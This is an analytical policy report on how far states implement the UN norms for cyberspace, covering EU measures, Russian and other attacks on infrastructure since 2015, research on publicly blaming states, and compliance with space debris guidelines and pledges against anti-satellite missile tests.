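Implementation means turning a norm into national laws, institutions and procedures. Pawlak and Rupp, writing for the Berlin think tank interface in July 2026, examined how far the EU had done this. They broke each norm down into questions, such as whether the EU has legislation, policies, institutions or partnerships to protect its critical infrastructure. They looked for answers in laws already in force and in published policies and arrangements. They left out proposals still under discussion and everything member states do on their own.

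Pawlak and Rupp found 55 measures that implement the norms, listed in 63 annex entries because some serve several norms. The most important is the EU's NIS2 Directive, which requires companies and public bodies in sectors such as energy, health and transport to manage cyber risks and report incidents. Member states must supervise them and enforce the rules. Some other measures require makers of digital products to handle security flaws, and others set up networks through which national response teams share warnings. Pawlak and Rupp judge implementation most robust where legislation defines duties, names an authority and provides for enforcement.

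They also found that the EU had put positive norms into practice more readily than prohibitive ones. The annex has about six entries for each positive norm and about four for each prohibitive one, but the contrast is clearer in the content of the entries. The four under norm f are a list of critical sectors, a declaration on how international law applies to cyberspace, a policy on cyber defence, and meetings and networks for cyber commanders and military response teams. The declaration may help a government recognise an illegal operation. But none of the four would stop a European state from attacking a foreign power grid, and the last two help its armed forces build and coordinate their cyber capabilities.

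Part of the difference comes from choosing the EU as the case. The member states are responsible for national security, and the EU has no hackers of its own to restrain. The study therefore cannot show whether France or the Netherlands holds back from operations it would otherwise carry out. A similar study of a single country would be limited by secrecy instead, because orders to a cyber command, unlike laws on power companies, are usually not public.

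The second limitation is that Pawlak and Rupp count a measure if its content matches a norm, whether or not the norm influenced its adoption. The study is thus evidence of compliance with the positive norms, but not of constraint. Some of the measures are older than the norms and cannot have resulted from them. The EU's directive on attacks against information systems dates from 2013, and one on the online sexual abuse of children from 2011. The European Commission proposed the predecessor of NIS2 in February 2013, more than two years before the experts finished their list of norms.

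Pawlak and Rupp acknowledge this and offer two explanations for why EU measures rarely mention the UN norms. The EU may have adopted the measures for its own reasons, in which case the norms had a limited effect, or officials may have absorbed the norms so thoroughly that they no longer need to cite them. The second explanation is possible but hard to disprove, since silence about the norms would support either one. Pawlak and Rupp's account of how norms spread includes a simpler explanation, which they call alignment. States that helped to write the norms based them on their existing practice, and so had little left to change.

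The norms may have done more in countries that started with fewer laws and institutions. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a checklist for implementing the norms in February 2025, and the African Union is working on guidelines. The EU supported Malaysia's cyber security agency while the country prepared its Cyber Security Act of 2024. Even in these countries, it is hard to tell how much the UN norms contributed, compared with European money and the wish to suffer fewer attacks.

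Few governments have explained in public how they carry out the norms. Pawlak and Rupp name Australia, Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Russia. The Russian paper, which uses a somewhat different list of norms, reviews the country's national legislation. It shows that a government can implement norms without restraining its own operations. A government implements norm g by making power companies secure their networks, which it has its own reasons to want. Restraint under norm f means giving up an operation that it could carry out and might find useful. Public doctrine is about as close as outsiders can get to seeing such restraint. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Force, which conducts offensive operations, published the principles it says it follows, including that its operations should be precise and calibrated, but outsiders cannot check whether it follows them.

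### Attacks on infrastructure since 2015

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers took control of operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened the circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The hackers also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the blackout. Ukraine blamed Russia. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, over this and several later attacks. Russia has denied responsibility. If the accusation is right, the attack was a clear breach of norm f, because the hackers deliberately interrupted a public service and it is hard to think of a legal justification.

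A year later, on 17 December 2016, malware that could send commands directly to switching equipment cut the power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The American charges also cover this attack, and the same norm applies to it.

NotPetya, in June 2017, did far more damage. Hackers planted destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread by itself through the networks of companies with offices in Ukraine. It disabled banks, ministries and transport systems there, and severely disrupted the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military. The attack is relevant to norm f and also to norm i, because it made companies distrust the software updates on which their security depends. Norm f concerns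 intentional damage, and the intent is clearer for the harm in Ukraine than elsewhere because most of the foreign victims were probably hit by accident.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers wiped tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to a satellite of the American company Viasat. Ukrainian forces and households in several European countries used the service. In Germany, an operator lost remote contact with some 5,800 wind turbines. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia in May 2022. The case shows the weakness of the phrase "contrary to its obligations under international law". A military communications link can be a lawful target in war, so a Russian lawyer could argue that the attack was not a breach. But the invasion itself was illegal, and the damage in other countries is harder to excuse.

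In May 2023 Microsoft exposed a Chinese hacking group that it named Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 American agencies and several allied governments reported that the group had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis or war, because its choice of targets and its behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. China denies any involvement. The agencies reported no sabotage, so the operation falls into the gap that norm f leaves on preparing for sabotage.

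In May 2025 the Czech government blamed a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security for a campaign, under way since 2022, against its foreign ministry's unclassified network, which Czechia classes as critical infrastructure. The EU supported Czechia and called on China to observe the UN norms, including those on critical infrastructure. But the group specialises in espionage, and the Czech government reported no destruction, so European governments in effect read the norms more broadly than the text of norm f allows. This reading may expand the norm if other states come to accept it, but it may also make the accusation easier to dismiss, since many governments spy on foreign ministries.

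On 29 December 2025 hackers attacked about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. At the farms they destroyed software in control equipment, and grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating power. At the heating plant, security software stopped them from wiping the computers. Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed groups linked to the Russian services. Poland's national response team traced the attack to a group that Western governments associate with Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security firm ESET pointed to the hackers behind the Ukrainian blackouts, who belong to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. No one lost heat or electricity, but the damage was deliberate and done in winter to a country at peace, so the attack falls clearly under norm f.

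The United States may also have breached the norm. On 3 January 2026, when American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, much of Caracas lost power. President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have", and The New York Times later reported, citing American officials, that a cyber operation had caused the blackout. Most residents lost power for minutes, but some districts near the raided base went without it for up to 36 hours. American aircraft were also striking targets in and around the city, so it is uncertain how much of the blackout came from hacking. If the report is right, the United States did something similar to the attacks on civilian power supplies of which it had accused Russia for years, though more briefly and as part of a military raid. Whether it breached norm f depends on whether the operation was lawful, which many international lawyers dispute.

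Other states have carried out similar attacks on a smaller scale. In April 2020 Israeli officials blamed Iran for an attempt to tamper with water systems, and two weeks later computers at an Iranian port failed in what The Washington Post reported was Israeli retaliation. Still, most known attacks that interrupted a service or destroyed equipment took place between a few pairs of enemies, above all in Russia's campaign against Ukraine.

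### Whether things would have been worse without the norms

Defenders of the norms can reasonably answer that a rule may be useful even if one powerful state breaks it. Their first argument, which the evidence partly supports, is that the eleven norms give governments a shared standard for judging conduct. Pawlak and Rupp note that many of the EU's statements on hostile cyber operations refer explicitly to the UN framework, and the EU has issued such statements in support of Georgia, Ukraine, Britain and Australia. Accused governments usually deny the act instead of defending a right to do it, so they seem to have some respect for the standard. But a shared standard does not necessarily change conduct, and the clause on international law makes this one hard to interpret. The next section, on public attribution, considers whether the blame that follows an accusation deters anyone.

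Their second argument is that much worse attacks have not happened. No cyber attack has left a large country without power for weeks, and states that are not at war have mostly spared each other's power grids. Norms may have contributed to that, but so may several other things.

Governments may have reasons other than the norms for not attacking power grids. They may fear retaliation, since most countries that could attack a grid have vulnerable grids of their own. They may also worry about effects they can't control, a concern that restrained governments before there were any UN norms. In 2003, according to a 2009 New York Times report, American officials dropped a plan to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts by hacking because they worried that the damage could spread through the world's financial system. Governments may also be saving their access for a war, as American agencies believe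 Volt Typhoon is doing.

Large attacks are also difficult, and some that would have been worse appear to have failed because of coding mistakes or effective defence, not because the attackers held back. In 2019 the security firm Dragos concluded that the hackers who struck Kyiv in 2016 had probably meant to disable protective equipment, so that engineers would damage the grid when they restored the power, but had made mistakes in their code. In April 2022 Ukrainian defenders, helped by ESET, stopped an attack on electrical substations that, according to a Ukrainian official, would have blacked out about two million people.

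The positive norms may deserve some credit here. If companies secure their networks and response teams warn each other quickly, fewer attacks succeed, so a norm can reduce harm without restraining any attacker. But it is again hard to show that governments acted because of the UN list, since the attacks themselves gave them a strong reason to act.

Better, more direct evidence of restraint would be released documents or officials' testimony showing that a government cancelled or narrowed an operation because the norms covered its target, especially if the operation was otherwise lawful and likely to succeed. A published order forbidding a cyber command to interfere with foreign hospitals or power stations in peacetime would be weaker evidence, but stronger than a speech at the UN. The order would be stronger evidence if the command obeyed it during a crisis.

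Outsiders could also compare targets. If a state's hackers regularly broke into foreign ministries and companies but, starting after 2015, avoided equally valuable and exposed targets that the norms protect, the norms would be a plausible cause. Norm k may offer the clearest test. It protects national computer emergency response teams, which hold information that any attacker would like to have or destroy, and it has no clause about international law to argue over. The EU's network publishes a list of its members' teams, so attackers cannot easily claim ignorance. The norm forbids harm to the teams' systems, which might not include quiet spying, so a researcher would have to look for sabotage. Sabotage is rare enough that a few years without any would prove little.

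## Naming and shaming: what public blame does to states that break norms

No court or penalty backs the eleven UN norms, so when a state breaks one, other governments often do little more than say so in public. In a public attribution, a government openly states that a particular state carried out a particular act. Officials often defend this as a way to "name and shame" offenders into better conduct. There is little evidence that it works, either for cyber attacks or for human rights, where researchers have studied shaming for longer. Blame may still help a norm survive a breach, although that is harder to test.

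### Four ways that blame could work

Public blame could support a norm in at least four ways, and each leads to a different prediction.

| How blame could work | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Reputation: the accused government loses standing that it values | It cuts back after the accusation, especially if it needs the accuser's good opinion |
| Pressure at home: citizens, courts or opposition parties take up the accusation | Blame changes more in democracies, where people can criticise their government safely |
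| Penalties: the accusation opens the way to sanctions or criminal charges | Conduct changes after the penalty, and more so when the penalty is costly |
| Restating the rule: other governments hear that the act was a breach | Third states repeat the rule and refrain from similar acts, even if the offender carries on |

Anyone can check the predictions about reputation, domestic pressure and penalties by watching the offender. The argument that blame restates the rule is harder to refute, because it can hold even if the offender carries on. Anyone who relies on it should therefore say what would count against it. This could include third states staying silent or copying the act, or accused governments no longer denying such acts and instead claiming a right to commit them.

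### Governments shamed over human rights

Hafner-Burton (2008), in *Sticks and Stones*, ran the first global statistical test of shaming, using data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She scored each country from 0 to 3 each year, with one point each for criticism from Amnesty International, from the magazines Newsweek and The Economist (counted together), and from the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at the country's record a year later on two scales, one from 0 to 8 for "political terror", such as killings, torture and disappearances, and one from 0 to 6 for violations of political rights, such as rigged elections. Her model controlled for each country's earlier record, wealth, population, wars, form of government and treaty commitments.

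Each additional source of criticism was associated with a 0.055-point rise in terror the next year and a 0.019-point fall in violations of political rights, though neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The pattern is clearer in the study's other tests. Torture and disappearances, taken separately, rose significantly after criticism, while violations of political rights were 0.07 points lower for each source three years later. These changes are small; a country that all three sources condemned would have improved by only about 0.2 points on the political rights scale.

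Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for the difference. A leader can hold an election or pass a law fairly easily, but may have little control over police officers and prison guards. Some leaders may also use violence to stay in power despite the reforms they concede.

Her results give little support to the idea that blame works through pressure at home. Democracies did not respond to criticism better than other countries. Foreign publicity can make matters worse, because it may encourage an opposition that an insecure ruler then crushes. Formal promises did not make governments more responsive either. In her model, political rights improved after criticism only in countries that had not ratified the relevant human rights treaty.

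Studies of shaming face the same selection problem as studies of treaties, since critics may single out countries whose conduct is already getting worse. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this with factors that should predict criticism but not abuse, including the size of a country's armed forces and the share of UN votes it missed. The results were broadly similar, but she warns of particular caution about those for terror, because these factors predicted criticism poorly. The size of an army also probably affects repression. Her study is therefore better evidence that shaming did not reliably reduce violence than that it increased it. Eleven years later, Snyder (2019), a political scientist who has developed a theory of backlash against shaming, still described the findings as mixed and hard to untangle.

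### Blame from rivals and blame from partners

Studies of shaming may find mixed results because they group together different kinds of accuser. Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that the effect of shaming depends on the relationship between accuser and accused, based on data on many countries, survey experiments and a study of criticism aimed at Iran.

She explains the reasoning in an essay for Public Seminar. A government that criticises a partner puts a valuable relationship at risk, so the partner is more likely to believe the complaint is sincere, and has something to lose by ignoring it. Criticising a rival carries little risk and may damage the rival's standing, so a government has reason to do it whether or not it cares about the norm. The rival can dismiss the charge as a smear, and its leaders may win support at home by defying foreigners. Governments therefore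 shame rivals most often, although shaming is least likely to work on them.

Terman's example of defiance is a 2009 Ugandan bill against homosexuality, some versions of which included the death penalty. Western governments condemned it and some suspended aid. Many Ugandans came to see the bill as a symbol of national independence, and parliament passed it, although by Terman's account President Museveni had wanted a milder outcome. The case shows how blame can make it harder for a government to back down. But the bill had strong supporters from the start, so it might have passed even without foreign criticism.

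In cyber affairs, the closest that blame between partners has come to working was in a dispute over spying. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led Germany to accuse the United States of monitoring Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. In January 2014, President Obama announced that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies unless it had a compelling national security purpose. The exception was wide, and outsiders could not check whether American agencies kept the promise. Rivals may also make concessions after being blamed, as China did when it made its 2015 pledge on commercial hacking after American accusations, though it also faced the threat of sanctions.

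### How governments accuse each other of cyber attacks

The United States made its first official public accusation over a cyber operation in 2014, when it charged five Chinese officers. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, collected 164 such accusations, 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. The governments made them through diplomatic statements, technical warnings, criminal charges and sanctions, and increasingly acted together with allies. Only some accusations referred to evidence, and few gave the government's level of confidence.

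An accusation can shame a government only if there is a rule that both sides recognise. Finnemore and Hollis (2020), in *Beyond Naming and Shaming*, argue that this is the main difference between cyber attacks and torture. A government accused of torture denies the facts or argues that the rule does not apply, rather than defending torture. The rules on cyber operations are less settled, and Finnemore and Hollis found that accusers did not invoke international law. The accused denied the charge or declined to comment, and did not change their behaviour.

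Accusations may help to create norms, according to a paper that Kristen Eichensehr reviewed for Jotwell. The paper treats an accusation as an "opening bid", a proposal that nobody should do such things. Other governments can accept the proposal, accept part of it or reject it. If similar accusations persist and spread, states may eventually treat them as evidence of what the law forbids. Eichensehr adds that governments should have to publish enough evidence for others to check, since false accusations would distort any rule that grew out of them.

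*Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025), an article in International Studies Perspectives, similarly argues that repeated accusations could become an international practice of signalling which acts are unacceptable. It examines official attributions between 2000 and 2023, using data from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents. The data help trace what accusers do, but they cannot show whether the accused would have launched more attacks if nobody had blamed them.

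Public accusations of cyber attacks are also lopsided. Egloff (2020), in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, points out that most of the companies that investigate attacks are based in Western countries and rarely expose Western operations, while governments publish the cases that suit them. A norm built from these accusations would mainly reflect Western complaints, so other states would have reason to doubt it.

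### When an accusation is worth making

Egloff and Smeets (2021) argue in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that more public attribution is not always better. They advise governments to decide in advance what they want an accusation to achieve, then weigh the quality of their intelligence, the severity of the incident, their relationship with the attacker and what they can do afterwards. An accusation may reveal how investigators identified the attacker, and they may lose a source of information as a result. The accused may also welcome the blame. If the terrorist group ISIS briefly took down British government websites, an official statement would not shame the group and might make it look more dangerous than it was. Similarly, a government that wants to appear free to ignore international rules may gain from an accusation that it has broken one.

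Accusations can have practical effects that do not depend on shame. When the National Security Agency announced that Russian military intelligence was exploiting a software flaw, its official Anne Neuberger explained that network managers repair a flaw faster when they know a foreign service is using it. Publishing technical details also forces hackers to replace their tools. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which found that the disclosures "unequivocally failed" if they were meant to deter, but that the groups did pause their operations afterwards. A group that loses an expensive, previously unknown tool has to rebuild, whereas one that uses common tools loses little.

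### The NotPetya accusation

In one of the most prominent cases of public blame, Britain and the United States accused the Russian military on 15 February 2018 of being behind NotPetya, the destructive software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017. Several allies joined them. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* quotes the minister, Lord Ahmad, as promising to keep "imposing costs on those who would seek to do us harm". Russia denied the charge, and TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018) quotes the embassy in London as saying it was "not backed by any evidence".

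The British statement was a poor way to restate a rule, because it mentioned neither the UN norms nor international law. It accused Russia of "continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty", but Britain does not regard sovereignty by itself as a bar to cyber operations, so the one principle the statement invoked was not a rule Britain considered binding. Estonia was clearer, as its foreign minister called on Russia to act in accordance with international law (The Baltic Times, *Estonia condemns Russia's cyberattack against Ukraine*, 2018).

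Most of what is known about the Russian operators' later actions comes from their accusers. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) lists operations by Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, which Britain holds responsible for NotPetya. In March 2018, within weeks of the NotPetya accusation, the unit tried to break into the British Foreign Office's computers, and in April it tried to break into those of a British defence laboratory. In October 2019 it attacked web-hosting companies in Georgia, defacing government, court and media websites and interrupting several national broadcasters. Britain also accused the GRU of scouting the organisers and sponsors of the Tokyo Olympics. The list also includes an attack on the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, but that cannot have been a reaction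 to the accusation because it took place six days earlier, on 9 February 2018.

Not all of these operations are evidence that the unit ignored the norms. The two British break-ins look like attempted espionage, which the norm on infrastructure does not cover, and they coincided with a wider quarrel after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury. The attack on Georgia is much stronger evidence, because its purpose was disruption and Georgia was not at war with Russia at the time. Investigators have since linked the same hackers to the attempt on Ukrainian substations in April 2022.

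Penalties followed slowly. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the GRU and several of its officers in March 2018, and cited NotPetya among its reasons. The EU waited until July 2020, three years after the attack, to freeze the unit's assets. Under EU rules, such sanctions are separate from blaming a foreign state, so European governments could punish the unit without all agreeing to accuse Russia. In October 2020 the United States charged six of the unit's officers. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the charges mainly restricted where the officers could travel.

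The GRU unit behind NotPetya has not released another program that spread as widely, which may be partly because of the accusation and the sanctions. But NotPetya also damaged Russian companies, so the GRU had its own reason not to repeat it. Both reasons for restraint appeared within a few months of each other, so their timing doesn't help distinguish between them.

A better argument for public attribution comes from events before 2018. Britain did not publicly blame the GRU for the Ukrainian blackouts of December 2015 and December 2016 until February 2020. That silence may have encouraged the GRU unit responsible and so contributed to NotPetya, six months after the second blackout. But Russia was fighting in eastern Ukraine throughout, and that probably influenced its hackers more.

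### Iran's attack on Albania

In July 2022 hackers stole data from Albanian government servers and then used software that encrypted or erased files. That September Albania accused Iran, cut diplomatic relations and gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave. According to the United States Institute of Peace, no country had previously broken off relations over a cyber attack. The United States supported the accusation and imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister. Axios' *Why Albania’s cyberattacks matter to the U.S* (2022) reported that a senior White House official regarded the accusation as a step towards establishing norms.

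The attacks continued after Albania broke off relations with Iran. The Cipher Brief reported further attacks, allegedly Iranian, on Albanian police and border-control networks within days. In February 2024, according to OODA Loop, Albania accused the same hacking group of an attack that affected 40 computers at its Institute of Statistics. Microsoft believed that Iran was retaliating for cyber attacks that it blamed on Israel and on the Mojahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian dissident group based largely in Albania. The dissidents stayed in Albania, so that motive remained, and Albania had already used its strongest diplomatic penalty.

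The exchange did more to support the rule than to make Albania safer. American officials accused Iran of disregarding "norms of responsible peacetime state behaviour", naming the standard, which the accusers had failed to do over NotPetya. According to the Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, Iran answered that it "rejects and condemns any use of cyberspace" to attack other countries' infrastructure, a reply that denied the act but accepted the rule.

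### The sceptics and the audience of third states

Sceptics argue that the states accused in these cases regularly deny the charge, face few consequences and carry on. Kello (2021), in *Cyber legalism*, calls this a "punishment problem", in which Western leaders repeatedly warn that attacks are grave but the attacks continue. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap* (2026), concluded that the United States still lacked a credible deterrent against Chinese hacking and needed to impose consequences for it. On this view, frequent accusations without serious penalties may do harm by showing attackers how little will happen to them.

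Sean Newell, a US Justice Department official, argued at an event held by RUSI, a British defence think tank, that the criminal charges of 2014 were a first step towards ending impunity. He said prosecutors now combine charges with court-approved technical operations that disrupt the hackers. The strongest evidence that charges work is that Chinese commercial hacking declined after them. But the decline may have had other causes, and China had more reason than Russia or Iran to protect its trade with the United States. The case for technical operations is stronger, because seizing a hacking group's servers can work even if its government feels no shame.

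The main reply to the sceptics is that public blame is aimed at third states. Governments that have never attacked a power grid may learn from an accusation that others would treat such an attack as a breach, and may be less likely to try it. The evidence supports only the early stages of this process. Since 2014, more governments have accused others, increasingly together, and the accused have mostly denied the acts instead of claiming a right to commit them. Nobody has shown that any third state gave up an attack as a result. The governments that join accusations are mostly American allies that already agreed with the accuser, so their support is weak evidence that the norm is spreading.

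### China's accusations against the United States

China began making its own public accusations in 2020. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the National Time Service Center, which sets China's standard time and serves its communications, power, transport and defence systems. According to Fortune (2025), the ministry alleged that the agency had stolen information from staff members' phones in 2022 and used 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's networks in 2023 and 2024. The ministry said it had evidence, but its post contained none. China has told other states that an accusation needs "genuine, reliable and adequate proof", according to EU Cyber Direct, a European research project.

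The two governments accused each other again in August 2026. The US Justice Department seized the internet domains of two hacking platforms. CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026) reported that the department alleged the platforms were run by a Chinese firm whose clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and its military. The next day Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that the Americans had no evidence. Lin said the attack on the time centre showed the United States was preparing for large-scale sabotage, and complained that Washington had never responded to that charge. American agencies had accused the Chinese group Volt Typhoon of the same kind of preparation.

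Terman's theory fits this exchange well, since each government dismissed its rival's charge and answered with one of its own. The exchange also somewhat supports the idea that blame helps sustain a rule. According to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026), Lin urged both countries to take the lead in observing international rules in cyberspace. Both now publicly treat preparing to sabotage another country's infrastructure as wrong, although the text of the UN norm barely covers it. But the accusations also give other states reason to suspect that both powers are doing it, and neither has offered to stop.

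## Space: limiting debris and renouncing satellite-destroying tests

Governments can often deny a cyber attack because outsiders seldom see the evidence. Activity in orbit is easier to watch, since ground-based radars and telescopes follow tens of thousands of objects. Anyone with the tracking data can work out which satellites came down on time and which ones someone destroyed. Compliance with two non-binding space norms is therefore better documented than compliance with the cyber norms. The first mainly calls for action. Under guidelines from 2002 and 2007, operators of satellites and rockets should clear up after themselves. The second is a prohibition, the pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests, which the United States was the first to make.

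### Why each operator would rather that others paid

A satellite in low orbit travels at more than seven kilometres a second, so a fragment the size of a marble can disable it. Every collision creates fragments that can cause more collisions. In 1978, the NASA scientist Donald Kessler suggested that this could become a chain reaction and make spaceflight too dangerous. In its annual Space Environment Report, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) expects collisions to keep adding debris to low orbit even if all launches stopped.

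Thin air slowly drags orbiting objects down. A dead satellite at 400 kilometres usually falls within a few years, while one at 800 kilometres can stay up for a century or more. The operator of a satellite in a high orbit therefore has to retire it while it still has enough fuel to lower its orbit, and so loses some revenue.

Suppose there are 100 operators of equal size. Each can bring down its dead satellites for $1 million, which prevents $5 million of damage spread evenly over all 100. If everyone pays, each operator avoids $5 million of damage. But an operator recovers only $50,000 from its own spending, so it does best if the other 99 pay and it does not. A company that owns 40 percent of the satellites would recover $2 million from its own $1 million, so it would clean up without any norm. SpaceX now owns more than half of all working satellites, so good behaviour in low orbit may partly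 reflect the company's own interest.

### What the debris guidelines ask for

Thirteen space agencies, including those of the United States, Russia, China, India and Europe, coordinate their work on debris through a joint committee. Its 2002 guidelines aim to release less debris in normal operations, prevent break-ups, remove objects after their missions and avoid collisions. Under these guidelines, an object should leave low orbit, the region below 2,000 kilometres, within 25 years of the end of its mission. The UN's shorter 2007 guidelines also recommend that operators limit the time dead satellites spend in low orbit, but don't specify a number of years.

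Under both texts, states should also avoid destroying satellites on purpose. The UN version allows a break-up that a state considers necessary, but it should happen low enough for the fragments to fall out of orbit soon. Several governments have since made parts of the guidelines a condition for a licence, so it is harder to attribute operators' behaviour to the voluntary text alone.

Outsiders can check only some of this. They can tell from a satellite's orbit whether it will fall soon enough, but they cannot reliably tell whether the operator drained its fuel tanks and batteries, which helps to prevent explosions. This matters because faults in propulsion systems caused 43 percent of the break-ups of the past ten years. In 2024 break-ups added more than 3,000 tracked fragments, most of them from such faults. ESA also deliberately leaves out who owned each object, so its figures show how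 well the world is doing as a whole but not which states or companies are responsible.

### How the denominator changes the compliance rate

ESA's analysts usually treat a satellite's mission as over once it has gone a full calendar year without manoeuvring, so the satellite figures end in 2024. The analysts then calculate how long the satellite's last orbit will take to decay. The figures shift a little between editions because this calculation depends on assumptions about factors such as solar activity.

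The table gives the percentage of satellites in low orbit that meet the 25-year limit. The first two columns of figures cover every satellite in the class. The other two, calculated from ESA's breakdown by mass, cover only some of them.

| Satellite's mass | All, missions ended since 1990 | All, missions ended since 2020 | Since 2020, without those that would fall in time and took no action | Since 2020, only those whose working orbit was too high |
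|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 96 | 99 | about 10 | 0 |
| 10 to 100 kg | 62 | 88 | 6 | 3 |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 70 | 92 | 87 | 8 to 11 |
| Over 1,000 kg | 62 | 57 | 31 | 12 to 26 |

Across all satellites, compliance is high and rising, but the heaviest satellites are an exception. They matter most in a collision because they contain the most material to break up. Their compliance rate stays between 56 and 62 percent whichever starting year is used.

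Most small satellites comply with debris guidelines because they operate in low orbits and fall out of them on their own. Without the satellites that fall on their own, the compliance rate for those under 100 kilograms is much lower. Many satellites this small have no engine, so their owners cannot bring them down after launch.

About 87 percent of satellites between 100 and 1,000 kilograms still comply in the third column, but only about a tenth do in the fourth. The difference comes from constellations, large fleets of satellites that work together. Their owners often bring old satellites down early from orbits that already met the limit. This clears the orbit sooner, but the 25-year rule did not require it. ESA reports that the success rate excluding naturally compliant satellites ranged from 5 to 85 percent over the past decade, with a rising trend. The top of that range depends on these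 early removals.

The last column is the closest to a test of constraint, since it covers the satellites whose owners had to give something up to comply. The ranges arise because the breakdown does not show which orbits some satellites occupied before a controlled re-entry. At most about a quarter of the heaviest satellites complied. Downs and colleagues would expect this, because compliance is lowest where it requires the greatest sacrifice.

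But the last column understates the guidelines' effect, because it leaves out operators that chose a lower orbit in order to comply. In 2018 SpaceX asked the American regulator for permission to move about 1,600 planned satellites from 1,150 to 550 kilometres, and gave the faster removal of dead satellites as one reason. The lower orbit also shortens the delay in internet connections, which SpaceX wanted anyway. If concern about debris decided the move, the norm influenced SpaceX before launch, and the column that counts every satellite is the better measure. Nobody can tell from orbital data how many operators chose a lower orbit for this reason.

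Rocket stages provide somewhat better evidence of effort. About 90 percent of those in low orbit leave within 25 years and about 80 percent within five, according to heise online's *ESA report warns of space debris and overcrowded orbit*. Excluding stages that fall naturally, the 25-year rate has ranged from 45 to 90 percent this decade. The share of stages that operators steer back into the atmosphere rose from 10 percent to over 65 percent in ten years. Controlled re-entry uses fuel that could otherwise lift cargo, so operators gave up some capacity, although ESA links part of the increase to the launch of large constellations.

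The clearest case is geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. Satellites there do not fall back to Earth on their own, so operators must act to comply. Under the guidelines, a retiring satellite should climb at least 235 kilometres, plus an allowance for the push of sunlight, to a graveyard orbit. In the past decade, operators attempted this with 85 to 100 percent of retiring satellites, depending on the year, and succeeded with 70 to 90 percent. The climb takes about as much fuel as three months of normal operation. Operators all depend on the same narrow ring, so they have a strong interest in keeping it clear. A voluntary norm seems to work well when compliance takes modest effort and largely benefits those who comply.

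ESA expects that even full compliance with the 25-year limit would not reduce debris in low orbit in the long run. In 2023 it cut the limit to five years for its own projects. Only about 40 percent of the heaviest satellites whose missions ended since 2020 meet the five-year limit. If launches and break-ups continue as they are, ESA projects a collision risk in low orbit four times higher than its first target for sustainability.

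### Four destroyed satellites

Since 2007 four countries have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile fired from the Earth.

| Date | Country | Height of the satellite | Tracked fragments | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | China | about 860 km | over 3,500 | over 2,500 still in orbit 18 years later |
| February 2008 | United States | about 250 km | about 170 | all fell within about two years |
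| March 2019 | India | about 280 km | about 130 | all fell within a little over three years |
| November 2021 | Russia | about 480 km | over 1,800 | re-entries peaked in 2022 and then declined |

The counts for China and Russia come from the Secure World Foundation, an American organisation that works on the safe use of space. The figures for Russian re-entries come from ESA (2025). The satellite's altitude matters more than the number of pieces, because air drag quickly removes fragments at low altitude. The Chinese test clearly breached the agencies' 2002 guidelines, which China's space agency had helped write. On the day of the Russian test, the seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to take shelter. The station was still manoeuvring to avoid the fragments in June 2022.

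The United States said that it shot down its failed satellite to stop toxic fuel from reaching the ground, but other governments suspected that it was also responding to China. India acknowledged that its own test was a weapons test. Its foreign ministry said that the test was done at low altitude so that the debris would fall within weeks, though some of it stayed up for years. Still, judging by that explanation, the norm against long-lived debris probably affected how India tested, though not whether it did.

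Accidents can create as much debris as weapons. The break-ups of 2024 added almost as many tracked pieces as the Chinese test but drew far less diplomatic protest. Governments find it easier to condemn another government for firing a missile than an operator whose old rocket stage has exploded.

### The American pledge and the UN vote

The Russian test largely prompted the American pledge, which Vice-President Kamala Harris announced on 18 April 2022. In December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions and 20 members not voting (UN General Assembly, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). Foye and Rosa Hernández (2022), in *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, describe the earlier committee vote as a sign of growing political support, though the resolution is not legally binding.

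Via Satellite (2022) lists the nine opponents: Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria. The Central African Republic had voted for the same text in committee five weeks earlier. India and Pakistan abstained in committee.

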